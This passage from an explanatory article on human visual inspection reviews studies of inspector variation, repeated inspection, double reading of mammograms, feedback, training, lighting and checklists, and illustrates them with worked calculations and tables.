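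Without such a check, managers can mistake a change in inspection for a change in the product. *Some Theory on the Influence of the Inspector and Environmental Conditions* describes inspection results as "marks on paper" and says that replacing some of the inspectors will change the results even if the items stay the same. At the circuit-board factory that Kujawińska and Vogt studied, the second inspection caught 41 percent of soldering defects on the first shift, 49 percent on the second and 62 percent on the night shift. Different people presumably worked on each shift, so the differences could be due to the hour, the inspectors or both.

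### Can a factory pick better inspectors?

Embrey found that differences between inspectors were the largest source of variation in almost every study of their performance. Ann Speed of Sandia National Laboratories, who contributed to the paper by See and colleagues, reports that differences between airport screeners also often far outweighed the effects of anything the researchers changed.

Some of this variation is luck. In the blade study, the inspectors' scores against the standard had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Chance alone would have produced about 9 points if all the inspectors had been equally skilled and all the blades equally difficult. The blades varied in difficulty, so chance probably accounts for less than that, but 26 blades are too few to rank 50 people reliably.

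Experience may explain another part of the differences between inspectors. *Visual inspection of aircraft engine blades* (Aust, 2022) found from eye-tracking recordings that experts searched blades systematically, while novices' gaze wandered. One study found that older inspectors did better, another that they did worse, and a third that age had no effect.

Psychologists have been trying to find a selection test for inspectors since at least 1920, when Link reported a correlation of 0.50 between tests such as card sorting and the output of munitions inspectors. But output measures speed, and a fast inspector may miss many defects. In 1945, Sartain found a correlation of 0.79 between a set of industrial tests and supervisors' ratings. Wiener later objected that supervisors probably rate inspectors on how earnest and cooperative they seem, and nobody knew whether such people find more defects.

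Harris designed a pencil-and-paper test for inspectors. In 1964 its scores correlated significantly with performance on three out of four electronics inspection tasks. Two years later, Harris and Chaney gave it to 26 inspectors of machined parts and found no significant correlation. The two jobs may require different skills. The airline inspectors' results also suggest that skill at one inspection task may not carry over to another, since the person who found the most cracks in the test panels found the fewest flaws on the aircraft.

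Speed's team ran the largest search for a test that predicts screeners' accuracy, with data from more than 1,000 screeners at 10 US airports over seven studies. They tried tests of visual search, mental rotation, finding shapes hidden in patterns, general intelligence and eyesight, as well as age and gender. None of these measures, alone or in combination, explained more than 4 percent of the variance in accuracy.

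A test that explains 4 percent of the variance in performance has a correlation of 0.2 with performance. If a factory used such a test to hire the better-scoring half of its applicants, the people hired would perform on average only 0.16 standard deviations better than the whole pool. The IBM inspectors' miss rates had a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points, so with a similar spread, the test would lower the average miss rate by about 0.9 percentage points.

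Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, got a much better result with 141 students who searched for a T among Ls, with a T present on 10 percent of trials. Five measures together explained more than half of the variance in their performance. But the best predictor was the same search with a T on 50 percent of trials, which correlated at 0.67 with the rare-target results. Tests of working memory, vigilance and control of attention each correlated below 0.3.

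Speed's team had also tested people on a search for Ts among Ls, and their scores barely predicted who would find weapons in luggage. Working screeners have already passed selection and training, which may have removed many people who would do badly on both tasks. Still, the two results suggest that a factory would learn more by testing applicants on its own product, with defects it has already verified, than with a general test. The test would need enough items to keep luck from affecting the score much.

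### When everyone agrees and everyone is wrong

OriginLab's *Tutorial for Attribute Agreement Analysis* notes that consistent ratings aren't necessarily correct. One blade inspector repeated all 26 verdicts but rejected 12 of the 18 good blades both times. This person was one of the four best inspectors in the study by repeatability alone.

Most of the wrong verdicts in that study came from inspectors misjudging the same blade twice. On average, the inspectors were wrong both times on 15 percent of blades and contradicted themselves on another 17 percent. One of the two verdicts on each contradicted blade must be wrong, so about 24 percent of all verdicts were wrong, and nearly two-thirds of those were repeated mistakes. Making the inspectors more consistent would not by itself have corrected the repeated mistakes.

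Inspectors can also make the same mistake. When Aust and Pons compared two inspectors, all four of their verdicts matched on 17 blades but were correct on only 15. With more inspectors, someone is more likely to disagree, and at least one of the 50 inspectors judged each blade correctly. But if a defect is hard for everyone to see, the only inspector who finds it may seem to be the one who needs retraining.

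Inspectors can agree often and still miss most defects. In See's preliminary results for foil tabs, accuracy ranged from about 10 to 90 percent across types of defect. If two inspectors each have a 10 percent chance of catching a defect, independently of each other, they will agree about it 82 percent of the time, nearly always because both miss it. The rate of agreement is the same if each has a 90 percent chance of catching it. A factory that measured only agreement could not tell which of these defects its inspectors usually miss.

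Comparing verdicts with a standard solves this problem only if the standard is right. In the fabric study, the standard was one specialist's judgement, so an operator who found a faint flaw that the specialist had overlooked would have lost marks for a false alarm.

The written standard can also leave out what matters to the customer. Embrey describes a firm, studied by Belbin in 1957, whose customers often complained about defects that nobody had told the inspector to look for. Many of the faults that the inspector rejected products for made no difference to customers. As the complaints continued, the inspector rejected more products for the wrong reasons. Even if a second inspector with the same instructions had agreed with every verdict, the customers would still have complained.

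## How much does inspecting again add?

Factories often inspect a batch again to catch what the first inspection missed. A second inspection usually finds additional defects, but fewer than a common calculation suggests, because inspectors tend to miss the same defects.

The calculation assumes that inspections are independent, meaning that a defect the first inspector missed is no harder for the second to catch than any other. If each inspection has a hit rate of *h*, then *n* inspections together catch this share of the defects:

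1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

Statistical Engineering's *Repeated Inspections* points out that looking at one thing twice is hardly the same as looking at two independent things, so two inspections that each catch 90 percent of defects need not catch 99 percent together. It calls the belief that they must a widespread misconception. If inspections were independent, two at 80 percent would miss only 20 percent of 20 percent, catching 96 percent of defects, and three would catch 99.2 percent.

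### When some defects are harder to see

Suppose inspectors catch 95 percent of the easier half of the defects and 65 percent of the harder half, so their average hit rate is still 80 percent. After two inspections, they have missed 0.25 percent of the easy defects and 12.25 percent of the hard ones. That is 6.25 percent of all defects, compared with 4 percent if every defect were equally easy to catch. The table also shows an extreme case, in which no inspector can see a fifth of the defects and every inspector catches the rest.

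| Inspections | Missed if all defects are equally hard | Missed if half are easy and half hard | Missed if a fifth are invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 6.25% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.2% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 20% |

In the middle case, the second inspector is as good as the first, but seven-eighths of the defects left after the first inspection are hard to find. The second inspector therefore catches only 69 percent of what remains.

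In general, the share of defects that two equally good inspectors both miss is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of the miss rate from one defect to another. In the example, that is 0.20² + 0.15², or 6.25 percent. The variance is never negative, so differences between defects can only increase the share that both inspectors miss. At IBM, inspectors' miss rates for five kinds of flaw on computer chips ranged from 6 to 56 percent. If the five kinds were equally common, two inspectors would both miss 11.4 percent of flaws, compared with 8.4 percent if all the flaws were equally hard to find.

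### What factories and laboratories measured

Belbin reported in 1957 on a factory that inspected ball bearings twice. According to Embrey, the first inspection found 63 percent of the defects and the second found another 16 percent. That was only 43 percent of the defects the first inspection had missed. An independent second inspection would have found 63 percent of them, or about 23 percent of all defects.

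Belbin did not state whether different people did the second inspection. If the same inspectors did both, they may have repeated their own mistakes. Invisible defects could also explain the result. The figures fit a batch in which inspectors could never see about 16 percent of the defects, and each inspection caught 75 percent of the visible defects that remained. A third inspection would then have added only four percentage points, and no number of inspections would have caught more than about 84 percent.

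The low-prevalence effect is another reason to expect less from a second pass, because the first inspector has already removed most of the defects. *The Two-Inspector Problem* (1986), by Drury, Karwan and Vanderwarker, calls this the fault rate effect and describes it as a limit on reinspection.

We can estimate its size with the imaginary inspector from earlier, who has a d′ of 2.49. If 10 percent of items are defective and both kinds of error are equally costly, the best cut-off catches 64 percent of defects, so about 3.9 percent of the accepted items are defective. A second inspector who fully adjusts to that rate will catch only 48 percent of the remaining defects, even if every defect is equally hard to see. Giving both inspectors the whole batch, including the items the first one rejected, would avoid this problem.

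Harris and Chaney (1969) had ten inspectors independently examine an electronic module. Embrey reports that the number of critical defects found rose with each additional inspector up to the sixth and then levelled off, while the number of less serious defects found kept rising. Embrey took this as evidence that different inspectors do not necessarily find the same defects.

The gains grew slightly up to the sixth inspector, which is odd because each new inspector has fewer undiscovered defects left to find, so the gains should shrink on average. Perhaps some of the better inspectors happened to come later in the order. The levelling off is also hard to interpret without knowing how many critical defects the module had. The first six inspectors may have found them all, or the rest may have been too hard for any of the inspectors to find.

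Schlegel, Boardman and Purswell (1973) got much better results from two inspectors. People spent 45 minutes inspecting a conveyor carrying Landolt rings, the broken circles that opticians use in eye tests. Screens kept each inspector from seeing what the other did. Purswell and Hoag give the miss rates for three experimental conditions but do not say how the conditions differed.

| Condition | Missed by one inspector | Missed by two | Expected from two if independent |
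|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8.7% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Second | 15.9% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Third | 9.7% | 2.8% | 0.9% |

These results are roughly what we would expect from independent inspectors. The false-alarm rate did not change significantly, though in theory it should have nearly doubled. But Embrey points out that the rings were much easier to judge than most factory products. Defects in such a simple item are about equally visible, so most misses are probably lapses of attention that a second person is unlikely to share.

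In a master's thesis from the same year, Waikar found that a second and a third inspector each reduced the number of defective items accepted, but further inspectors did not. This doesn't prove that the inspectors tended to miss the same defects. If each caught 80 percent of defects independently, a fourth inspector would raise the total caught from 99.2 to 99.8 percent, an improvement that could easily go undetected in a small experiment.

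### Vials that failed on every pass

Drug manufacturers inspect vials for lint, black specks and other particles. *Visual Inspection Goes Viral* (Torbeck, 2010) describes a plant whose inspectors examined every vial three times. They rejected more vials in the second inspection than in the first. They rejected fewer in the third, but still some.

Inspectors also reject some good vials, so there can still be many rejects after most of the defective vials have been removed. The table shows what would happen to 10,000 vials, 100 of them defective, if each inspection independently caught 80 percent of defective vials and rejected 2 percent of good ones.

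| Inspection | Defective vials rejected | Good vials rejected | Total rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Second | 16 | 194 | 210 |
| Third | 3 | 190 | 193 |

On the third inspection, the inspectors find only three defects but reject more than two-thirds as many vials as on the first. Someone who saw only the number of rejects might think many defects remained. The inspectors look at 125 vials for each defect they catch on the first inspection and about 600 on the second.

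But these figures don't explain why the second inspection in Torbeck's account produced more rejects than the first. Something must have changed between the two. The second group of inspectors may have been stricter, or the first may have worked in worse conditions. Particles inside the vials may also have moved to where inspectors could see them.

Torbeck estimates that a single inspection is 80 to 85 percent effective. After every vial has been inspected, a company's quality unit commonly checks a sample of 200 to 500 and sends the whole lot back if the sample fails. Most companies stop after three rounds and refer the lot to a review board. The sample mainly helps reveal a complete breakdown. In the example above, about 0.2 percent of the vials that pass the first inspection are defective, so a sample of 200 would contain no defective vials about two-thirds of the time.

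### Two readers for every mammogram

European breast-screening programmes usually have two people read each mammogram, a practice called double reading. These programmes provide much larger tests of whether two inspectors' errors are independent than the factory studies do.

In an Oslo trial of 24,301 women, four radiologists separately read each woman's images. Two used only ordinary two-dimensional mammograms, one of them with software that marked suspicious areas. The other two also had three-dimensional images. Skaane, Østerås and colleagues (2023) report in *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis* that screening found 230 women with cancer. Of the two radiologists using only ordinary mammograms, one identified 146 of these women and the other 152. Together they identified 175.

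If the two readers' misses had been independent, both would have missed about 28 of the cancers, but they both missed 55. The second reader still found 23 or 29 cancers that the first had missed, depending on which reader we count first. That is about half as many as we would expect if their misses had been independent.

A later review found that nine of the 55 cancers were invisible on the ordinary mammograms. Both readers also missed the other 46, when we would expect about 23 if their misses were independent. Some of the visible cancers must have been harder for everyone to recognise.

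The two readers of the three-dimensional images both missed only three of the 230 cancers, fewer than we would expect if their misses were independent. This is misleading because the count leaves out any cancer that no reader of the ordinary mammograms found. Another 51 cancers came to light between screenings, and the later review judged that 22 of these had been visible in three dimensions. If neither reader spotted any of the 22, both missed 25 of 252 cancers, compared with the 14 or 15 we would expect from independent misses.

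In the same trial, Skaane and colleagues examined 28 spiky-looking cancers that readers found only on three-dimensional images, and that one of the two readers of those images missed. In 13 cases, the reader who missed the cancer had spent less time on the images than readers typically spent on a healthy woman's. On review, all 28 cancers were visible enough to warrant action. The misses seem to come more from hurried searching than from an inability to recognize such cancers, so a second reader has a good chance of catching them.

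In laboratory searches for rare targets, however, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that a pair of observers missed no fewer targets than the better of the two would have missed alone. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) therefore tested whether a screening service could make better use of the second reader's time.

In the double-reading condition, two students independently searched each image and a third settled disagreements. Only 4 percent of the images had a target. In the other condition, one student searched each image, and extra images with known targets raised the share with a target to 44 percent. The students knew about the extra images and received feedback on them. Reviewers then checked the targets the students reported.

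The first experiment used letters hidden in visual noise, and the second used fuzzy discs that looked more like tumours. In both, a single reader with extra images tended to find more targets than double reading did, but also raised more false alarms. With the discs, false alarms almost tripled, to about 20 percent, and d′ showed no sign of improvement. Chen and Howe recommended against a clinical trial. Each experiment had only seven pairs of initial readers, so a small difference in d′ could have gone unnoticed. Still, a single reader roughly matched double reading in d′, which suggests that the second reader's ordinary verdict added little.

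### Who has to object?

A factory with two inspectors has to decide what to do when they disagree. It can reject an item if either inspector does, reject it only if both do, or ask a third inspector to decide. The table shows the results of these rules for a batch of 10,000 items with 100 defective ones, assuming independent inspectors who each catch 80 percent of defects and reject 5 percent of good items.

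| Rule | Defects caught | Good items rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One inspector | 80 | 495 |
| Either of two objects | 96 | 965 |
| Both of two object | 64 | 25 |
| A third settles disagreements | 90 | 72 |

Rejecting an item when either of two inspectors objects raises both hits and false alarms, while rejecting it only when both object lowers them. Waikar found that when every inspector had to recognise a defect before the group could reject an item, larger groups rejected fewer defective items.

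A single inspector could also catch 96 percent of defects by rejecting items more readily. But with a d′ of 2.49, that inspector would reject about 23 percent of good items, compared with just under 10 percent for the pair. Adding a second inspector therefore improves the ability to tell good items from defective ones, as long as the two make different mistakes.

Using a third inspector looks best in this example, and only about one item in ten would need a third look. The main weakness is that the third inspector never sees a defect that the first two both missed.

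Breast-screening programmes have different rules for combining readers' decisions. In Córdoba, Spain, a woman is recalled for further tests if any reader wants her to be, according to *Interval cancer in the Córdoba Breast Tomosynthesis Screening Trial (CBTST)*. English programmes settle disagreements by arbitration. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* reports that, among women attending for the first time, first readers wanted to recall 9.57 percent and second readers 8.86 percent, while the final rate after arbitration was 7.52 percent. Under Córdoba's rule, at least 9.57 percent of the same women would have been recalled.

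The choice of rule for combining verdicts matters much less if inspectors adjust to it. Drury, Karwan and Vanderwarker modelled inspectors as signal detectors who do not shift their cut-offs far enough, and used a computer to find the best rewards and penalties for each one. Two inspectors did better than one, but the choice of rule changed performance by only 5 to 10 percent. How far the inspectors fell short of the ideal cut-off mattered even less. The best strategy stayed much the same when the quality of incoming items changed, if each inspector's rewards were right for the situation.

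Suppose 1 percent of items are defective, a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and two inspectors each have a d′ of 2.49. If either inspector can reject an item, each should object only when fairly sure, catching 76 percent of defects alone. Together they catch 94 percent and reject 7 percent of good items. If both must object, each should do so on weaker evidence, catching 96 percent of defects alone. Together they then catch 93 percent and reject 6 percent of good items. The total harm from errors is the same under both rules, and 39 percent lower than the best that one inspector could do.

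Real inspectors may not adjust their cut-offs that well. An inspector who isn't told the rule can't adjust for it, and in that case the large differences in the earlier table are more realistic. Adjusting the cut-offs also doesn't help with defects that neither inspector can see.

### Does a second checker make the first one careless?

People may put in less effort when someone else is responsible for the same task, which psychologists call social loafing. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested this by having people cross-check an automated system, alone or with a partner, while doing other tasks. People with a partner who expected only the team's performance to count made fewer checks and found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, so each pair did no better than one person.

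A 25 percent loss should not usually cancel the benefit of a partner. If the partners' misses were independent, the pair would still find more failures than one person working alone, unless that person found at least 89 percent of them. The participants must have been close to that level when working alone, or tended to miss the same failures as their partners. When people with partners expected feedback on their individual performance, they each did about as well as people working alone, and having a partner helped again.

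Loafing doesn't always happen. In *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (Bertović, 2016), people evaluating inspection data who believed someone would repeat the task after them tried as hard as those working alone. In a second experiment, people did better when checking the work of a more experienced colleague, although Bertović had expected them to relax. Bertović suggests that some people may work harder to make up for a partner's possible failings, but acknowledges limitations in the method.

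Some older experiments found that people perform better when they work together. Lion and colleagues (1975) compared one inspector at a three-lane conveyor with two inspectors facing each other across six lanes. The pair found more defects and made fewer false alarms, which the researchers credited to working in unison, competition and the chance to talk. Embrey doubted that relief from boredom mattered much, since each session lasted only 12 minutes. Morrissette and colleagues also found that people monitoring a laboratory display did better together than apart.

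In Schlegel's experiment, detection fell less over the session with two inspectors than with one. Embrey thought competition might have kept them alert, even though they couldn't see each other. But detection would fall less with two inspectors even if each got worse by as much as one working alone. If each inspector's miss rate rose from 5 to 15 percent and they missed defects independently, the share missed by both would rise only from 0.25 to 2.25 percent.

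These results are easier to reconcile if people work hard when others can see how well they are doing. A factory can encourage this by recording each inspector's verdicts separately and testing each inspector with known defects. These measures may matter more on ordinary shifts than in experiments. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* describes a 90-minute study in which people found fewer quality errors when they thought they were working with a robot. One of the researchers, Linda Onnasch, expects the loss of motivation to be much greater on longer, routine shifts with little feedback.

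### Keeping the second check independent

Inspectors who know each other's verdicts can end up making the same mistakes. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) analysed 83,265 Scottish mammography examinations in which the second reader could choose to see the first reader's opinion. Second readers agreed more often when the first reader was more experienced than they were. The study found no link between how often a pair agreed and how many cancers they detected, but it did not count cancers that surfaced between screenings. It also cites Dutch research in which readers who could not see each other's opinions recalled more women and found more cancers.

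Inspectors who talk to each other can influence each other's standards as well as their verdicts on particular items. Torbeck describes another drug company whose inspectors had no written limit for spots on vial stoppers. After one inspector mentioned seeing more spots than usual, the others began finding more, and the reject rate rose from 5 percent to more than 20 percent. Some of the spots were so small that managers couldn't see them even when the inspectors pointed them out. A second inspection by the same group would have confirmed many of these rejections.

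Working together can also reduce accuracy directly. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to spot misrouted trains during a 32-minute simulation. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Embrey warned in 1976 that a team might overrule its most accurate member, or that group pressure might keep that member quiet.

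*Check Mate* (Watson and Sides) notes that high-hazard industries sometimes rely on two-person checks in their formal safety cases, despite a lack of evidence for them. *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine studies from aviation, chemical manufacturing and psychology. None found that two people detected errors better than one.

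This conflicts with the Oslo trial and Schlegel's experiment, where a second person clearly helped. If one of two checkers works as well as someone alone, and the other can only add to the errors found, the pair will find at least as many errors as one person. So if a pair does no better, the checkers must have put in less effort, interfered with each other or missed nearly the same errors. The reviewed studies may also have been too small to detect modest gains.

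A required second check may not happen. Human Reliability's *Checking is important for everyday life but can be critical* (2024) describes a hospital ward where two nurses had 12 patients, plus two who needed one-to-one attention. The rules required the nurses to double-check every intravenous infusion, which was impossible with that workload.

Checking in a different way can find defects that a repeat of the same check would miss. In Oslo, a second reader of ordinary mammograms added at most 29 cancers, whereas the readers with three-dimensional images found 55 that both readers of ordinary mammograms had missed. Part of that gain came from the three-dimensional images being better, not just different. The second checker can also be a machine. In a Swedish study of about 58,000 women, summarised in *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*,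 one radiologist and an AI system together detected 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists.

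## What makes inspectors more accurate?

The best-supported way to make inspectors more accurate is to tell them quickly which of their verdicts were wrong. When one glassworks did this, its inspectors missed half as many faults. Suitable lighting and strong contrast also help. The evidence for training, advance warnings and checklists is less consistent, and much of it comes from single studies in the 1960s and 1970s.

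### Faster feedback

*An Industrial Study of the Effects of Feedback and Fault Density* (Drury and Addison, 1973) examined inspection at a glassworks that, according to Embrey, made tubes for colour televisions. Inspectors checked every tube, and special examiners rechecked samples of the accepted and rejected tubes. After 12 weeks, the inspectors began to get their results sooner. The share of faults they missed then fell by half, and their sensitivity (d′) rose significantly.

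For an inspector who had been missing 20 percent of faults, this would mean catching 90 percent instead of 80. The imaginary inspector from earlier could also reach 90 percent by rejecting more readily, but would then reject about 11 percent of good items instead of 5. The rise in d′ suggests that the glass inspectors got better at telling faulty items from good ones, rather than only rejecting more readily.

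Drury and Addison also worked out how to estimate inspectors' error rates from samples like these. If *a* is the share of items the inspectors accept, *x* the share of rejected items that are really good, and *y* the share of accepted items that are really faulty, then

hit rate = (1 − *a*)(1 − *x*) / [(1 − *a*)(1 − *x*) + *ay*]

false-alarm rate = (1 − *a*)*x* / [(1 − *a*)*x* + *a*(1 − *y*)].

Any factory that rechecks some of its accepted and rejected items can use these formulas, but the hit rate is hard to estimate when faults are rare. For example, an inspector might catch 80 of the 100 defects in 10,000 items and reject 2 percent of the good ones. A sample of 500 accepted items would then contain about one missed defect. Finding one would give the correct hit rate of 80 percent, but finding two would lower the estimate to 67 percent.

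Drury and Addison had many weeks of data, so chance probably doesn't explain their result. The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem, because something else at the factory may have changed at the same time. Drury and Addison also judged the inspectors against the examiners' verdicts, so inspectors who learned to copy the examiners' mistakes would have seemed to improve even though customers received no better glass. The inspectors kept getting fast feedback for the remaining 11 weeks, so the study can't show whether the gain would have lasted without it.

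### Does feedback inform or motivate?

Feedback can teach inspectors what a fault looks like, or it can make them try harder. Feedback that teaches has to identify the item and the fault, but a weekly score might be enough to motivate them.

Embrey thought that feedback helped at least partly by motivating people. In laboratory tasks where people watch for a signal, feedback improves detection even though there is very little to learn about the signal. Experiments from the 1960s found that the benefit carried over to later sessions without feedback. But the psychologist John Annett argued in 1969 that researchers could explain the effects without appealing to motivation.

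The false feedback in Kunar's cancer-search experiments contained no information about what cancers looked like, and it did not significantly change d′. The glass inspectors' d′ did rise, which suggests that they learned something about the faults. But motivation could also have raised it, since inspectors who daydream less will have a higher measured d′ even if they are no better at spotting faults when paying attention.

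A 1965 study by Martinek supports the idea that information helps by itself. People searching aerial photographs for military targets used either a guide to mistakes earlier interpreters often made or a guide to what the targets looked like. Those with the guide to mistakes made fewer false identifications and found about as many targets. They received no feedback on their own work, so they apparently learned from other people's errors.

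The evidence on other ways to motivate inspectors is weaker. Embrey notes that many companies ran "zero defects" campaigns, but that the performance measurements in the published reports were too imprecise to support clear conclusions. In a case from 1957, a factory let its roller-bearing inspectors go home once they met their quota. This seemed to work, but it also gave them a reason to hurry, so a factory that copied the scheme would need to measure missed defects as well as output.

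### Training people to recognise defects

Purswell and Hoag blamed many inspectors' errors on poor training. They also recommended retraining inspectors regularly, because people's idea of a defective item changes over time.

In the 1960s, Chaney and Teel developed one of the best-known training methods, "job sample instruction", with inspectors of machined parts and of photomasks, the patterned plates used to make electronic circuits. Inspectors judge test items with typical defects and then learn which of their verdicts were right. Chaney and Teel's 1967 study of machined-parts inspectors compared training, visual aids and both together. Embrey describes the training method but not how much each remedy helped. He also complains that reports of training schemes often emphasised the money saved instead of explaining the technique or how it was evaluated.

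Better training can save time even if it doesn't make people more accurate. In 1974 Brock and others designed a course for people who examine X-ray images of industrial parts. Trainees saw examples of defects, practised with full feedback, and moved on to harder images when they passed a test. They reached the required standard in an average of 10.9 hours instead of 80.

Embrey ran two controlled experiments on training, using slides made from real photographic film. A fifth of the slides had "insensitive spots", places where the coating had not stuck, which appeared on the screen as tiny points of light. Each slide was visible for a fifteenth of a second.

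The first experiment had 21 students in three groups. The cueing group read before each training slide whether it would be defective. The feedback group read after each answer whether it was right, and the control group practised without cues or feedback. Everyone judged 500 slides before training, 100 during it and 500 the next day.

Neither kind of training reliably improved sensitivity. Compared with the control group, the cueing group became significantly stricter about calling a slide defective. This was an improvement under the experiment's scoring, which treated misses and false alarms as equally bad. With one defective slide for every four good ones, the best β (the measure of strictness) was 4, and people had started well below that. In a factory where misses are much worse than false alarms, the same change could do harm.

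Embrey suspected that 100 slides were too few to improve sensitivity. In the second experiment, 20 people aged 16 to 19 had two training sessions of 500 slides each, with different combinations of cues, feedback and scores. Their sensitivity rose slightly when the defect rate varied during the tests, but fell slightly when it stayed constant. Embrey found the fall hard to explain.

In the tests with a varying defect rate, sensitivity rose most among people who had trained with a constant rate and with cues or feedback that became less frequent. This fits earlier work suggesting that people can come to depend on cues and feedback. False alarms fell most after training that combined cues, feedback and a summary of results, but people also found fewer defects.

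These results are weak evidence for any particular method, because only one person tried each combination. Embrey also ran 360 significance tests on separate blocks of the constant-rate sessions, and about 18 would have seemed significant by chance even if training had no effect. The slides may also have been shown too briefly for training to help much. But the experiments do show that a thousand practice items with good information don't guarantee better discrimination.

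More recent factory evidence is scarce. *Quality control in the optical industry*, a case study of lens inspection, found that new inspectors had no structured training. It also reported that researchers in Europe had published very few studies of inspection in 25 years, although demands for quality had grown. Research continued in the United States, particularly on aircraft inspection. The FAA's *Human Factors in Aviation Maintenance* (1993) covered training, lighting and the design of inspectors' work cards.

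### Training people where to look

Search training could help more than recognition training when inspectors never look at the defect, especially if it makes a random search more systematic.

Some people may need this training more than others. Modern Casting's *Better Than Hit or Miss* reports that people's cognitive style, as measured by a test, correlated with their performance on a visual search task. People who were both fast and accurate on the test made more accurate decisions in the task than the other three groups. The article suggests using the test to screen new operators or to find out who needs more training or inspection aids, but it says training can't improve underlying cognitive ability.

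Searching more thoroughly can increase false alarms, as the two-stage model predicts. People whom Powers and others trained to search aerial photographs in a structured way found more targets but made more false identifications. Another method, adapted from speed-reading courses, halved search time without changing accuracy. A factory could use the saved time to inspect more items or to search each one longer.

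Some researchers have tried guiding the inspector's eyes. *Training for Systematic Search Using a Job Aid* tested a cursor that moved across the screen for inspectors to follow, and looked for the speed at which they performed best. Speed matters because inspectors can't examine each area properly if the cursor moves too fast, and waste time if it moves too slowly.

Novices can also learn by watching where experts look. Mehta and others (2005) showed novices an expert's scanning pattern in real time during a virtual-reality simulation of aircraft inspection. See and colleagues report that this improved the novices' search and their detection of defects. The method is promising because good inspectors often can't describe exactly how they search. But an expert who skips an area because it rarely cracks will teach novices to skip it too.

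### Telling inspectors what to expect

Information given before inspection, called feedforward, can help inspectors search by telling them where defects are likely, and help them judge by reminding them what a defect looks like. It can also change their criterion if it makes defects seem more or less common.

According to Embrey, the steel-hook inspectors discussed earlier, from Sheehan and Drury's *The analysis of industrial inspection* (1971), had a higher d′ when they knew which type of defect would occur. But the study had only five inspectors, and its d′ values depended on the untested assumption that the evidence from good hooks varied as much as the evidence from defective ones.

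A later controlled test, by Zunzanyika and Drury in 1975, was less encouraging. They gave some inspectors feedforward about the type of defect to expect, some feedback on their results, and some both. A control group inspected the same batches, in which 10, 20 or 30 percent of items were defective, without either. The differences between the kinds of information were no larger than the improvement the control group made through practice. Improvement that follows a remedy may therefore be due to practice instead. Practice is a less likely explanation at the glassworks, though, because the inspectors there were already doing the job before the feedback changed.

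Feedforward can also make inspectors overlook defects that nobody warned them about. Suppose an inspector has eight seconds for an item and needs four seconds on average to find a defect by random search. If the inspector correctly judges every defect they find, they will catch 86 percent of defects. Now suppose someone lists likely trouble spots covering a quarter of the surface, and the inspector spends half the time on them.

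| | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Defects caught in the listed places | 86% | 98% |
| Defects caught elsewhere | 86% | 74% |
| Overall, if 80% of defects are in the listed places | 86% | 93% |
| Overall, if 25% of defects are in the listed places | 86% | 80% |

An inspector with a good list of places where defects are likely catches more defects overall, but misses almost twice as many of the defects in unlisted places as an inspector without one. The list does more harm than good if fewer than about 52 percent of defects are in the listed places. An accurate list may become misleading when a supplier or machine changes, so a factory should update it using defects found by people who don't have the list.

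### Samples, light and magnification

An inspector who has to remember the standard may gradually change it. Purswell and Hoag often found that factories had not given inspectors an example of a defective item to refer to as needed. They suggest samples, pictures, or a written or recorded description. Samples should help most with judging whether a mark is a defect, since they can't help an inspector who never finds the mark. Pairs of items just inside and just outside the limit would be especially useful.

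Purswell and Hoag also recommend testing inspectors' eyesight. Some factories rewarded good production workers with inspection jobs without checking how well they could see, which Purswell and Hoag considered a fairly common cause of poor inspection. Where eyesight is the problem, glasses would cost much less than another inspector.

Brightness and contrast affected people's performance most in the 1973 conveyor experiments by Cochran, Purswell and Hoag. People did best when the item's brightness was about 100 footlamberts (340 candelas per square metre), similar to a bright computer screen. Their performance changed by only about two percent between 75 and 115 footlamberts, and got worse in brighter light. They also needed at least 60 percent contrast between the defect and its background to perform near their best.

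More light can make up for poor contrast when both are very low, but Purswell and Hoag thought it would help little at the levels usual in industry. A factory with adequate light should therefore try changing the background or the angle of the light before buying brighter lamps. Purswell and Hoag don't give separate figures for misses and false alarms. Better contrast should improve sensitivity, but it may also make harmless scratches easier to see.

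Noise can also affect accuracy. In a 1972 experiment by Ehlers, people inspecting circuit boards found fewer defects with 90 decibels of background noise than with 50 or 70. But detection fell during the 70-minute session at 50 decibels and not at the higher levels, so complete quiet may not be ideal. The inspectors raised only 10 false alarms among 19,000 good circuits.

Magnification makes small defects easier to see, but the inspector sees less of the item at once and has more areas to search. It can also change what counts as a defect. *Training's the Problem Or Is It* (1985) describes a factory where inspectors used different lenses, and those using one lens could not always see defects found with another. The factory needed to specify the magnification as part of the standard, because retraining the inspectors would not have solved the problem.

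More magnification is not always better. *Sample records for visual inspection process* summarises the case of a circuit-board factory that was losing $298,240 a year to rejected products and whose inspectors had sore eyes and headaches. The factory reduced the inspectors' use of magnifying glasses, replaced glaring inspection templates, set a fixed inspection sequence, and stopped having inspectors check components that an electrical test already covered. Rejection costs and the share of defective boards at customers' sites both fell. We can't tell which of the four changes helped, but giving inspectors less to check may have mattered as much as improving their view.

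See and colleagues suggest that augmented reality could reduce the need to search by projecting instructions onto the work or displaying them in a headset. They give no measurements of how this affects accuracy.

### Does a checklist help?

Pilots began using checklists after a Boeing aircraft crashed in 1935 because the pilot had forgotten to unlock some of its controls. A checklist suits that problem well because the pilot knows how to unlock the controls and only has to remember to do it, but an inspector with a checklist still has to notice the defect.

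*The Effect of Job Performance Aids on Quality Assurance* (Fosshage, 2014) tested a checklist with 24 people who watched someone build two Lego models and reported any errors. None of them did quality checks for a living. The builder deliberately made seven errors in each model. Each observer had the checklist for only one model, half for the first and half for the second. The checklist described the kinds of error to look for, including wrong markings, and encouraged observers to ask questions and stop the builder if necessary.

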